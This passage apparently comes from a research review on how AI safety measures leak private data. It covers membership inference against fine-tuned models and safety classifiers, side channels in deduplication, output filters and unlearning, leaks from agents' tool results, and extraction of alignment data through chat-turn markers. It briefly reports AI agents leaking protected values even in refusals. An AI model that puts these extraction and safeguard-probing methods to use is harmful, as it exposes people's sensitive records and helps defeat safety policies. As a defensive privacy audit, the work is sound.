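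The same study shows why extraction and membership inference should be treated as separate risks. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores, 713 were in the training data, so the attack worked on them better than chance. Yet the researchers could not realistically extract any of them, because even the most exposed one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An insurer that tests only whether its model reproduces records could therefore miss that the model reveals whose records it was trained on.

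Attackers who see only a chatbot's answers have less information, but they can still try membership inference. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of a text, collected many continuations and measured how many short word sequences they shared with the real continuation. Collecting more continuations made the attack more accurate. The attack worked less well on GPT-4o than on OpenAI's older models.

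### Why post-training data are more exposed

Fine-tuning usually involves far fewer examples than pretraining, and developers often train on them several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) shows how much this can reveal about those examples to an attacker who has the original model and can read the probabilities that it and the fine-tuned model assign to each word.

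Their attack uses only the words that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Training on a text raises the probability of each correct next word, with a push proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. If p is already 0.95, this factor is only 0.05, and both models will predict the word well whether or not the text was in the fine-tuning data. If p is 0.1, the factor is 0.9, so the correct word becomes noticeably more likely, even if the model still ranks a different word higher.

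The score is the sum of the increases in log-probability at these failed predictions, divided by the sum of the decreases. Suppose a text has four failed predictions, with changes of +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The score is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which suggests the text was in the fine-tuning data. Changes of +0.2, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.3 would give 0.5, which suggests it was not. The attacker needs to run each model only once per text and does not have to train anything.

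Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of news from a dataset called XSum and tested the attack on these and 10,000 others. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found these shares of the members:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
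|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

In the fully fine-tuned Llama-2, the attack still found 98.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If the insurer had fine-tuned that model on 100 of 10,000 customers, an attack this accurate would flag about 98 of the 100 and wrongly flag about ten others. LoRA greatly reduced the leakage in this comparison, but on another set of news texts, the attack found 46.7% of members in a LoRA-tuned Llama-2 at a 1% false-positive rate. In a smaller test on GPT-2-XL, it found 54.1% of members after only one pass over the training data and 90.2% after three.

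Safety training resembles this case more than it resembles pretraining. Its datasets are small by comparison, developers may go through them more than once, and they are used late in training, when examples leave the clearest trace. But the experiments used ordinary next-word training on news, encyclopedia articles and similar text. Preference training works differently, and later tests of membership inference on preference data take this into account. Commercial providers also rarely give outsiders both the original model and full word probabilities. However, a company that fine-tunes a public model and releases the weights gives attackers everything they need to use this method.

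### Does training against jailbreaks increase the leak?

Developers often harden a language model much as they would an image classifier. They take a forbidden request, generate disguised versions that the model wrongly answers, and train it to refuse them. If the results for image classifiers carried over, making the model harder to jailbreak would also make the original requests easier to identify.

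A brief literature search found no study that measured membership leakage in the same language model with and without training against jailbreaks. The experiments on fine-tuned models show that safety-training data could leak, but they do not show whether training against jailbreaks increases the leakage.

The results for images may not carry over directly to text requests. The size of a change to a picture can be measured, and robust training covers every change up to a set size. There is no comparable measure for a request that has been turned into a poem, translated or hidden in a role-play, and developers can train on only a few of the possible disguises. The model might learn a general rule about the request's purpose, which would help it on new requests and make its training examples less distinctive. It might also memorise the particular request from seeing so many versions of it.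 A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same requests, one with the disguised versions and one without, and running the same membership attack on both.

### An attack on safety classifiers

*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that safety classifiers can expose their training examples. It studies classifiers that label prompts or conversations as safe or unsafe, including one meant to recognise users in emotional distress. Such a classifier needs realistic examples of people in crisis. Someone, such as a former partner, who already has a copy of a user's message could use the paper's attack to find out whether the message was in the training set with the label "distress".

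The researchers simulated the attack as follows:

1. They split each dataset into parts with no examples in common. For the distress classifier, two training sets had 800 examples each, and a calibration set had 500.
2. They fine-tuned one classifier on each training set, starting from the same language model. One served as the target and the other as the reference, and then they swapped the roles.
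3. They trained a third classifier on the calibration set and used it to score all the candidate examples. They kept those for which it gave the correct label the lowest probability, in equal numbers for each label. These are the boundary examples, the ones near the line between safe and unsafe.
4. For each remaining candidate, they calculated log(target's probability for the correct label) − log(reference's probability for that label). A high score suggests that the target had trained on the example.

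The third classifier is separate so that the model used to choose the difficult examples isn't also used to test whether they were in the training set. Choosing these examples tells the attacker which records are worth testing, but doesn't make any single record easier to identify. The success rate on them therefore doesn't apply to the whole training set.

Hughes and colleagues report in their abstract that an attacker could, at a 5% false-positive rate, recover 19% of the conversations flagged as showing distress, 3.5 times as many as with existing methods alone. The detailed results leave some doubt about what produced this figure. The closest number in the paper's tables is 18.9%, for a distress classifier built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but the table lists it under the ordinary likelihood-ratio attack, without boundary selection.

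A 5% false-positive rate is also a lenient standard for judging the attack. An attacker who tested 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 45. The result would be more worrying if the attacker already had good reason to suspect that a particular person was in the data.

The evidence of leakage doesn't depend on the disputed figure. Classifiers of single prompts leaked much more when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights than when they used LoRA. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the ordinary likelihood-ratio attack found 44% to 49% of the three Llama classifiers' training examples after full fine-tuning, and 14% to 17% after LoRA.

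Boundary selection raised the AUC further in most of the comparisons, by 0.12 to 0.16 for safe examples under LoRA and by 0.04 to 0.08 for unsafe ones. In a separate test on posts from an online depression forum, it raised the AUC to 0.87, from between 0.61 and 0.65. But that test, like the others in the study, used only 20 boundary examples per label. With samples this small, an AUC could easily be off by 0.1, and a true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate means little, because one false alarm among 40 non-members is a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

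The attacker also benefited from a reference classifier that had the same design as the target and learned from similar data, and from access to the target's exact probabilities. A commercial service may reveal only whether it blocked a message. The classifiers were small by commercial standards, with at most 12 billion parameters and 5,000 training examples, and Hughes and colleagues describe their longer conversations as synthetic. The study shows that safety classifiers can leak whether an example was in their training data, but it did not test a classifier that a company has deployed.

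### Why borderline cases leak most

Suppose the insurer's classifier learns from a message in which Maria wrote, "I can't keep doing this every month." She might be complaining about her premiums or describing despair. A staff member who knew the rest of her story labelled the message as distress.

A reference classifier that has never seen the message might give that label a probability of 0.4. If the target gives it 0.9, the attack's score is ln(0.9 / 0.4), or about 0.81. General knowledge of how people express distress doesn't explain the target's confidence, so the target probably memorised this message and its label. An explicit statement of suicidal intent would score much lower. Both classifiers might give its label a probability of 0.99, whether or not the target had trained on it, and the score would then be zero.

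The experiments fit this account. For all four language models used, the attack worked best on the tenth of examples where the third classifier's confidence in the correct label was lowest, and came closest to chance on the tenth where it was highest. Subjects on which people disagree also tended to leak more. In a dataset of harmful prompts, the AUC for "controversial topics" was between 0.66 and 0.73, depending on the model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC was 0.74 for hate speech and lower for categories with clearer definitions, such as financial crime and drug abuse.

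A developer can't easily leave out these cases, because obvious examples add little to a classifier's training, while borderline ones determine how it separates complaints from cries for help. Borderline examples also tend to come from real conversations, because staff who invent examples are likely to write clearer ones. The insurer would therefore have to protect these examples most carefully, and removing them would weaken its classifier the most.

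### Filtering, noise and paraphrasing

Hughes and colleagues first considered whether a developer could filter out the vulnerable examples by their content. They converted the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and checked whether boundary examples lay unusually far from their neighbours. They found no statistically significant difference with any of three kinds of embedding, so a filter that looks for unusual texts would probably miss these examples. The developer could still find them as the attacker does, with a separately trained classifier, but deleting them would remove the borderline cases that the safety classifier needs.

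Adding noise to the output worked better. This defence requires no retraining. It adds a small random number to each of the classifier's raw scores before converting them into probabilities, which blurs the slight differences in confidence that the attack relies on. At noise scales of up to 0.1, the attack's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.05, while the classifier's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. At a scale of 0.5, the AUC for the smallest Llama model fell from 0.87 to 0.70, still well above chance. The amount of accuracy lost for a given improvement in privacy varied considerably between models.

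The experiment did not cover one weakness of this defence. If the classifier draws new noise for every query, an attacker can submit the same message 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise to about a tenth. The developer could limit repeated queries or always return the same noisy answer to the same text, but an attacker might get round either measure by changing a comma. Adding noise only to the output therefore does not remove the need to limit what the classifier memorises.

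How a developer fills gaps in the data also affects privacy. Messages from people in crisis are rare, so a company may repeat the ones it has. When Hughes and colleagues trained on two copies of each example, the average AUC on boundary examples rose by 0.11, and with four copies it rose by 0.14. When they used a language model to write paraphrases instead, the AUC fell by 0.08 and 0.10 respectively, and the classifier was still more accurate than one trained without the extra data. Paraphrasing was the only approach they tried that improved both accuracy and privacy.

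The paraphrasing result gives some reason to hope that training a chatbot on many versions of a forbidden request would not expose the original. But that experiment used ordinary rewordings, whereas adversarial training selects the versions that the model handles worst. In the image experiments, training on worst-case versions increased the leak.

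## What filters, refusals and unlearning reveal about the data

Safety classifiers leak because they memorise examples, but a defence can also leak without memorising anything, as in the earlier example of a filter built from a customer list. A data-cleaning step or a standard refusal can leak in the same way. If the defence's behaviour depends on whether Maria Keller's record is in the data, anyone who observes that behaviour learns something about the record, even when the defence blocks exactly what the insurer wanted blocked.

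*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) calls these leaks side channels, by analogy with attacks on encryption that exploit timing or error messages instead of the cipher itself.

By the definition of differential privacy, a filter that reliably blocks private text and lets other text through will reveal what is on its list. Suppose a filter lets a certain sentence through 1% of the time if it is on the insurer's private list. With ε = 1, removing the sentence from the list can multiply that chance by at most 2.72 (ignoring δ), so the filter would still have to block the sentence at least 97% of the time. Even with ε = 3, it would have to block the sentence about 80% of the time.

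### How deduplication links one record to another

Developers routinely remove repeated items from training data to reduce memorisation. This usually helps privacy, but it also makes one record's inclusion depend on whether another is present.

Suppose the insurer trains a classifier to label messages as complaints or praise. Its data filter deletes every message that occurs more than once, even if the copies have different labels. An attacker has a copy of a message that Maria may have sent, and adds it to the data with the wrong label, "praise".

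| | If Maria's message was in the data | If it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Maria's message (complaint), the attacker's copy (praise), Ben's message (complaint) | The attacker's copy (praise), Ben's message (complaint) |
| Data after deduplication | Ben's message | The attacker's copy (praise), Ben's message |
| Likely label for Maria's message | Complaint | Praise |

The attacker only needs to tell whether the model learned the mislabelled copy, which is so odd that learning it leaves a strong trace. This is much easier than finding a trace of Maria's own message, which the filter has deleted.

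Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the robust-training experiments, with 250 target images. The table gives the share of members that each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%:

| Deduplication rule | Ordinary likelihood-ratio attack | Attack using deduplication | Copies the attacker added per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all copies | 2.7% | 98.0% | 1 |
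| Keep one of each set of exact copies | 2.7% | 40.9% | 1 |
| Keep one of each set of near copies | 2.9% | 90.4% | 8 |

Without deduplication, the best earlier attack that also added data found only 6.3%. Deduplication that keeps one exact copy weakens the new attack, because the attacker's copy has an even chance of being the one kept. Using eight near copies instead restores most of the attack's strength. Each had a similarity of about 0.9 to the target, enough to count as a duplicate, but only about 0.81 to the other copies, which was too low. Deduplication therefore keeps all the copies if the target is absent and removes nearly all of them if it is present.

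The attacker must already have the target record and be able to add training data, which limits the threat. A company that trains on customer feedback gives outsiders a way to add data, although they may not control the labels. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a text version of the attack that could reveal an unknown word in a form, such as a diagnosis, when the attacker knows the rest of the form, but they report no measurements for it.

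Filters against poisoned data can create the same dependence. In federated learning, participants train on their own data and share only the resulting model updates. One defence gives less weight to updates that look alike, since they may come from one attacker using several accounts. By imitating a particular participant, the researchers could tell with 85% accuracy whether that participant was present, compared with 67.5% without the side channel.

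Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because leaving repeated records in the data would expose more people. Varying the similarity threshold at random would not help much, since the attack still works when its guess of the threshold is off by about 2%. The insurer could instead remove duplicates only within each customer's own messages, so that no customer's record affects whether another's is kept. But text repeated across customers would then stay in the data, and the model would be more likely to memorise it.

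### How an output filter reveals its list

Some coding assistants, including GitHub's Copilot, can block output that matches their training data. If such a filter is exact, any long enough passage the model produces can't have been in the training data. It is harder to conclude that a passage was in the training data because the model doesn't produce it, since the model may have been unlikely to write it anyway.

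If users can turn the filter off, an attacker can compare the model's output with and without it. If the filter is always on, the attacker can choose a context in which the model would almost certainly write the passage, so if the model doesn't write it, the filter probably blocked it. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a sentence about Maria was in the data, and the unfiltered model would write it 99% of the time. One failure to write the sentence raises that 1% chance to about 50%, and a second independent failure raises it to 99%.

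Debenedetti and colleagues used Copilot's filter to estimate when GitHub had collected its training data. They took code changes of different ages from a popular public project and checked which ones Copilot would reproduce with the filter on. Copilot could reproduce all the sampled changes made after October 2021, so they concluded that GitHub had last collected data around then. The filter seemed to match text approximately, which caused some errors for earlier changes. The attack still worked, even though the filter's details were secret.

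They also tested whether a filter could reveal whole secrets. They gave GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, a simulated filter that blocked any run of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) found in the training data. They added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter's list without training the models on them, so any leak had to come from the filter. Starting from the standard opening line of a key file, the attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. The success rate was almost the same for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

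Limiting the number of queries would make recovering a key much slower. It would protect Maria less, because checking one guessed sentence about her takes far fewer queries.

A filter would be safer if it didn't depend on private records. For example, the insurer could block every statement about a named person's medical claims, so that the filter treats Maria the same as an invented person. This would also block Maria's legitimate questions about her own claims, unless the insurer handled them separately after she logged in. The filter would also miss private facts that its general rules don't cover.

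Filters that look for suspicious requests can expose other users' queries. Some record the queries of all users and reject a new one that closely resembles an earlier one, because repeated small variations may indicate an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues submitted 2,000 images, half of which simulated users had already sent, and used the rejections to classify every image correctly as previously sent or new. Keeping a separate history for each user would prevent this, but an attacker could then avoid detection by spreading queries over several accounts.

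### What this does to a differential privacy guarantee

Training with differential privacy does not protect the data if a filter that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover depends on the same records. The simplest case is an output filter that checks answers against the training data, because the noise added during training does not affect what the filter blocks.

When training data is deduplicated before a model is trained with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee covers the deduplicated dataset, not the data originally collected. Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near copies of one target image to CIFAR-10, removed duplicates and then trained models with differential privacy. Removing the target from the collected data changed 256 of the examples that reached the training stage, but the calculation of ε assumed that only one would change.

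They then attacked the models and used the bound on membership inference to estimate how large ε must really be.

| ε calculated for training alone | Minimum ε estimated for the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

At ε = 7.5, one record can change a probability by a factor of about 1,800, so the guarantee no longer limits an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The exact figures deserve some caution because the experiment's 128 models are too few to observe such large ratios by counting, so the estimates presumably depend on assumptions about the distribution of the attack's scores. But they agree with the direct evidence that deduplication exposes the target.

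A valid guarantee has to cover every step that uses the data, from the first filter to the last. If one record can affect 256 others, the simplest way to guarantee ε = 1 for that record is to train with ε = 1/256, or about 0.004. That would require so much noise that the model would probably be useless. Debenedetti and colleagues consider extending differential privacy to complex filters an unsolved problem.

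### Records that the developer rejected

Developers also filter data by quality or usefulness and train on only part of what they collect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoLA* that this selection can expose even the records that were considered and then left out. Being considered can itself be sensitive if, for example, the candidates came from an HIV screening programme.

Their attack reruns a selection rule on many overlapping batches of data and counts how often the rule picks each record. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with nine selection rules, assuming the attacker knew the rule and the share of data kept. The attack had to distinguish all the records considered, including those rejected, from records that were never considered. Its average AUC was 0.61 when the developer kept 20% of the data and 0.97 when it kept 60%. The AUC of the likelihood-ratio attack, which relies on the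 trained model, stayed between 0.51 and 0.62.

In a test on Pythia-160M, a small language model, Li and colleagues report that their attack reached an AUC above 0.8 without knowledge of the selection rule. However, the attack computes its score from the candidate texts and a separate model that compares their meanings, and it barely uses the target model. A simple comparison of word counts also did better than all the other attacks they tried, which suggests that the texts considered and those never considered differed in vocabulary. The study gives good reason to include selection in a privacy audit, but weaker evidence that the finished model reveals which records the developer rejected.

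Choosing records at random would remove the preferences this attack detects, but the developer would lose the gains in efficiency and quality that selection was meant to provide.

### When a refusal discloses the secret

A model can refuse a request and still disclose the information. If a stranger asks about Maria and the model replies, "I can't discuss Maria Keller's knee operation on 4 March," it has disclosed the operation and its date.

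In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested AI agents that handle protected business data. In 895 adversarial trials, 52 final answers contained a protected value. Of these, 27 were refusals that quoted the value, and 25 came from agents that complied with the request. A test that counts every refusal as a success would therefore have missed just over half of the leaks.

The protected values were in the prompt context, so these cases don't show that the models had memorised anything in training. Most of the leaks came from a few of the nine configurations tested, and three never leaked.

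Lee and Lee's remedy was to keep the value from reaching the model. When they only told the model about its duty to protect certain fields, the fields still reached it in all 105 test cases. When they automatically removed those fields from the data a tool returned, none reached it. But the rule removed only named fields, and in all seven further cases it let through values that appeared elsewhere. The insurer could remove a "diagnosis" field this way but would miss a diagnosis that staff had typed into a free-text note.

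A refusal that quotes nothing can still confirm a guessed secret if the model responds differently to right and wrong guesses. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports behaviour in one model that might allow this.

The insurer could give the same brief refusal to every question about a person's records, whether the person is a customer, isn't one, or doesn't exist. The responses would have to match in every way a user can observe. This would make the assistant less helpful. OpenAI's safe-completion training, for instance, rewards refusals that offer useful alternatives, but tailoring those alternatives to the case gives the model more opportunities to leak information.

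### How unlearning can reveal what a model was meant to forget

A developer can use unlearning to make a model stop answering questions about someone, but the model's unusual refusals may show whom it was meant to forget. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could find the forgotten questions without knowing them in advance. Earlier attacks generally started from a known question and tried to recover its answer, or picked the forgotten item from a list of candidates that included it.

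The attacker in their study sees only the model's text and has a set of ordinary questions that were not in the forget set. The attacker splits these questions into names and templates, recombines them and looks for unusual refusals. Suppose the model refuses "Where was this person born?" only for Maria, but refuses "What is this person's salary?" for everyone. The birthplace refusal suggests that Maria was in the forget set, but the salary refusal reveals little because it applies to every name. The attacker updates its estimates after every answer and directs more queries to the names and templates that look most informative.

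Au and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three standard test sets. One method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to prefer a refusal. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model not to give the answers it is meant to forget. LUNAR makes the model's internal activity on the forgotten questions resemble its activity when it says "I don't know".

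In every run with one forgotten target, the attack identified the target correctly. For one test set, it needed 5,000 queries out of about 804,000 possible combinations. It then reconstructed between 86% and 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the test set. The results also varied by method:

| Unlearning method | Share of forgotten questions recovered | Share of reconstructed questions that were correct |
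|---|---|---|
| DPO | 96.6% | 58.6% |
| NPO | 94.3% | 53.0% |
| LUNAR | 78.0% | 79.9% |

The researchers counted a question as recovered if another language model judged that it had the same topic as a forgotten one, even if the wording differed. Many of the reconstructed questions were wrong, especially with DPO and NPO, because those methods made the model refuse related questions too. An attacker would therefore get a good list of what the developer may have removed, but a fair number of the entries would be wrong.

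On one test set, the NPO models hid the forgotten answers so well that their outputs had no words in common with them, but the attack still recovered 96.1% of the questions. The question alone could harm Maria. If the model refuses to discuss her psychiatric care but answers similar questions about other people, a stranger may infer that she received such care.

The attack depends on the forgotten name also appearing in questions the attacker already has, so it would be harder to use against a person who appears only in the forget set. When the researchers made a model forget two people or items at once, the attack always ranked both above the others, but its estimate of how many had been forgotten was sometimes wrong.

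Randomly rewording refusals would probably not stop the attack, because the attack also compares their meaning and combines evidence from many queries. Making the model refuse more widely would hide the target somewhat better, but would also block harmless questions and might still leave a detectable boundary. Au and colleagues suggest aiming for a model whose responses don't reveal whether a question is in the forget set, but they did not build or test such a defence.

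Retraining without the forget set avoids teaching the model a special refusal, but it takes a lot of compute and may not protect the removed data if an attacker has the old model. Wu and colleagues, cited by Au and colleagues, recovered removed data after exact unlearning by comparing the models from before and after it.

### Why testing only the final answer misses leaks

Tests of unlearning usually check only the model's final answer to a question. An AI agent produces much more text than that, including its reasoning, its requests to tools and the results they return. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked six such channels and, for each question, counted a leak if the secret appeared in any of them.

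This can change the result considerably. Suppose a tester asks ten questions. The final answer reveals the secret on question 1, the agent's summary reveals it on questions 2 to 5, and a tool result reveals it on questions 4 to 7. Counting only the final answers gives a leak rate of 10%, but the agent has leaked the secret on seven of the ten questions.

Yu and colleagues placed invented personal details in the model's weights, its prompt or a searchable database. In one case, a defence removed a man's date of birth from the final answer, but the date still appeared in the database search results. When the details were in the prompt or the database, agents leaked them on 22% to 86% of questions. Two standard unlearning tests report no leak in these cases because they examine only the weights. Unlearning the weights couldn't have removed these details, so the rates don't measure leakage of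 memorised training data.

Yu and colleagues tested 20 published unlearning methods on secrets in a model's weights and found none that demonstrably removed the information. One method that trains the model to refuse resisted their questions, but they could not verify that the secret was gone. Only a method that corrupts the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged hid the chosen secrets while keeping the agent usable. The researchers used a fixed set of questions and did not adapt them to earlier answers, so a determined attacker might extract more.

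Hiding an agent's reasoning and tool results from users would close some of these channels but make the agent's work harder for users to check. Testers also need to confirm that the agent still works. In one control experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on other people's records, which contained no information about the targets. The agent leaked nothing on any channel, but only because it had stopped following the required format and failed on 92.8% of the questions.

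## What an attacker gains from recovered safety-training data

Leaked safety-training data can expose people such as Maria Keller and might also help someone defeat the policy. An attacker who recovered the insurer's examples would learn which pretexts the insurer had prepared for, and could look for one it had missed or try to train the refusals away. There is good evidence that post-training data can leak, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could then use it against the policy.

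### Recovering post-training data from open models

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered post-training data from OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The developers of both models had published their training data, so the researchers could check what they had recovered. An attacker has no reason to extract data that anyone can download, but the experiment suggests what might happen with an open model whose data are secret.

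The attack exploits the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins in a chatbot's input. Developers usually introduce these markers in post-training, so the model learns to associate them with post-training data. Given the markers without a question, it tends to write both a question and an answer, and some of these closely match its training examples. The attack doesn't directly apply to commercial chatbots, where the provider controls the markers, although Barbero and colleagues think a user might be able to imitate them.

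OLMo 2's first round of post-training used about 939,000 questions and answers. The researchers collected a million outputs from the 13-billion-parameter version and looked for the training example closest to each. How many training examples they counted as recovered depended heavily on how they measured closeness.

### Why string matching undercounts

A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. Two 200-character texts that differ by 60 edits have a score of 1 − 60/200, or 0.7. With the usual threshold of 0.9, Barbero and colleagues found almost no memorisation in 100,000 outputs.

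They then compared the texts' embeddings by cosine similarity, which gives identical texts a score of 1. After reading pairs at various levels of similarity, they set the threshold for memorisation at 0.95. By this measure they found at least ten times as much memorisation.

One of their examples shows why. The model wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same sum, correct answer and explanation as a training example, but different wrong options. The embedding score was 0.986, while the string score was only 0.699. A question about loan interest had an embedding score of 0.97 and a string score of 0.43, because only one version included answer options and a worked solution.

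The better measure depends on what the developer wants to protect. Suppose the insurer trained its assistant to refuse a caller who claims to be Maria's husband and asks about her knee operation. If the model writes the same exchange about an invented patient, Anna Vogel, and her hip operation, an attacker learns which pretext the insurer trained against but nothing about Maria. Comparing embeddings would correctly identify this as a leak of the policy data, but would overstate the harm to Maria's privacy.

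A high score doesn't prove memorisation either. A model that has learned how school maths problems usually go will sometimes write a problem that resembles one of 939,000 examples. One pair above the threshold differed in whether Emily had been 54 or 55 inches tall and whether she had a brother or a sister. Comparing the outputs with similar problems that the model had never seen would show how much of the resemblance comes from learned style.

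### What a model trained on the recovered data regains

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the recovered data were useful. They trained the base version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 recovered examples, which they had filtered and processed with Google's Gemini 2.5. They compared this model with a copy trained on the original data.

The model trained on recovered data scored higher than the copy on school arithmetic (78.5% against 73.8%) and slightly lower on a broad test of knowledge (60.5% against 61.2%). It did worse on harder maths (17.1% against 20.8%) and much worse at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). On the other four tests, it came within half a point of the copy or did better.

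These results show that the extracted data can replace much of the original set, but they don't show that the data is useful because it was memorised. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), which can transfer skills even if none of the outputs is memorised. The comparison also leaves out the base model's scores, so it doesn't show how much the recovered data reproduced of the improvement from post-training.

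Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" for any examples that steer a model's behaviour, including maths and reasoning problems. They don't report what share of the recovered data concerned safety, and none of their eight tests measures refusals. Most of the examples they print are maths problems. One printed training example touches on safety. It asks for a story and tells the model to leave out any refusal. The closest output was about a film character, and its similarity score was 0.80, well below the threshold. The experiment therefore shows that post-training data can leak, but not how much safety-training data would leak.

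Recovered refusals would also help a competitor more directly than they would help someone trying to break the rules. The competitor could use them to train another model to refuse, while the person trying to break the rules would learn only what the examples reveal about the insurer's methods.

### How a request can leak when training scores only the answer

When developers train a chatbot on a question and an answer, they usually calculate the loss on the answer alone, so training never directly makes the question more likely. Barbero and colleagues still recovered questions as well as answers, so this practice may not protect the forbidden requests in safety-training data. They offer a possible explanation.

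Let Q be the question, A the answer, θ the model's weights and η the size of one training step. The gradient ∇ log P is the direction in which changing the weights raises a log-probability fastest. Training on the answer moves the weights to

θ′ = θ + η ∇ log P(A | Q; θ).

For a small step, the effect on the question is approximately

log P(Q; θ′) ≈ log P(Q; θ) + η ∇ log P(A | Q; θ) · ∇ log P(Q; θ).

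The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, learning the answer also makes the question more likely. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the answer's gradient is (2, 1) and the question's is (1, −1). Their dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so a training step on the answer with η = 0.1 raises the question's log-probability by 0.1, which makes the question about 10% more likely. If the question's gradient were (−1, 1), the dot product would be −1 and the question would become about 10% less likely.

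Barbero and colleagues present this as speculation, and they don't show how often the two gradients align in a real model. Still, the insurer shouldn't assume that a forbidden request is safe from extraction because training scored only the refusal.

A model can also store questions during reinforcement learning, though this might seem even less likely because the training rewards good answers that the model generates itself. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained this way on maths problems, sometimes reproduced training questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before the training to 10⁻⁵ after it, and the researchers don't know why.

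### Confirming that a preference pair was in the data

An attacker who already has an example can test it with membership inference, as in the earlier experiments on safety classifiers. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, adapted the attack to preference data, in which each record contains a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Their method, PREMIA, measures how preference training changed the model's relative liking for the two answers:

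score = π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) − π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x).

Here π_θ is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. Suppose training multiplied the probability of the refusal to Maria's supposed husband by 1.8 and the probability of an answer that disclosed her operation by 0.4. The score is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, which suggests that the pair was in the data. For a pair that wasn't, the ratios might be 1.2 and 0.9, for a score of 0.3.

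*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) uses a version based on the average log-probability per token, which keeps long answers from producing extreme ratios. For each answer, it subtracts the reference model's average from the trained model's. It then subtracts the rejected answer's difference from the preferred answer's.

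DPO, which trains directly on such pairs, uses almost the same quantity. Its loss on one pair is

−log σ(β [log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))]),

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. Lowering this loss widens the gap between the two answers, which is what the attack looks for. The main alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), first trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then trains the chatbot on its own answers, which the reward model scores. The chatbot never trains directly on the pairs.

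Feng and colleagues found that the attack worked much better against DPO than against PPO. With Mistral-7B and pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, its AUC was 0.93 against DPO and 0.52 against PPO, where 0.5 is chance. On a dataset that taught the model to write positive film reviews, the AUC against DPO was only 0.56. The researchers think this task was easy enough for the model to learn the general rule quickly, without much need to memorise pairs.

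PREMIA tests whether a model has learned which of two answers people preferred, and PPO did well at hiding this. But Barbero and colleagues recovered word-for-word questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was also trained with PPO. An insurer that uses PPO might therefore hide its staff's preferences and still leak the requests they judged.

Neither of Feng and colleagues' datasets concerned safety. Yang and colleagues used an equal mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs from the AI company Anthropic. Their attack on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model trained with DPO, had an average AUC of 0.80 across three training runs. Each run tested only 83 to 100 pairs from the training data and an equal number from outside it. The AUC also combines helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, so it doesn't show how exposed the harmlessness pairs alone were.

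PREMIA also requires a lot of information. The attacker needs both answers, plus the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model assign to them. The reference model doesn't have to be an exact match. When Feng and colleagues used one from the same family as the target but of a different size, the AUC on Stack Exchange was still 0.86 to 0.88.

An attacker trying to get around the use policy learns very little by confirming that a particular prompt and response were in the safety-training data, because they can find out whether the assistant refuses a certain pretext by trying it.

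### Whether similar data weaken the refusals

The best evidence that knowing the safety data might help an attacker comes from research on fine-tuning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training weakens a model's refusals more when the new data resembles the data used to train those refusals.

They ran each example through a chat model without safety training, took the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at the end of the answer, and compared these lists using cosine similarity. For two lists a and b, the similarity is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each safety example's score was its average similarity to the examples in the later fine-tuning task.

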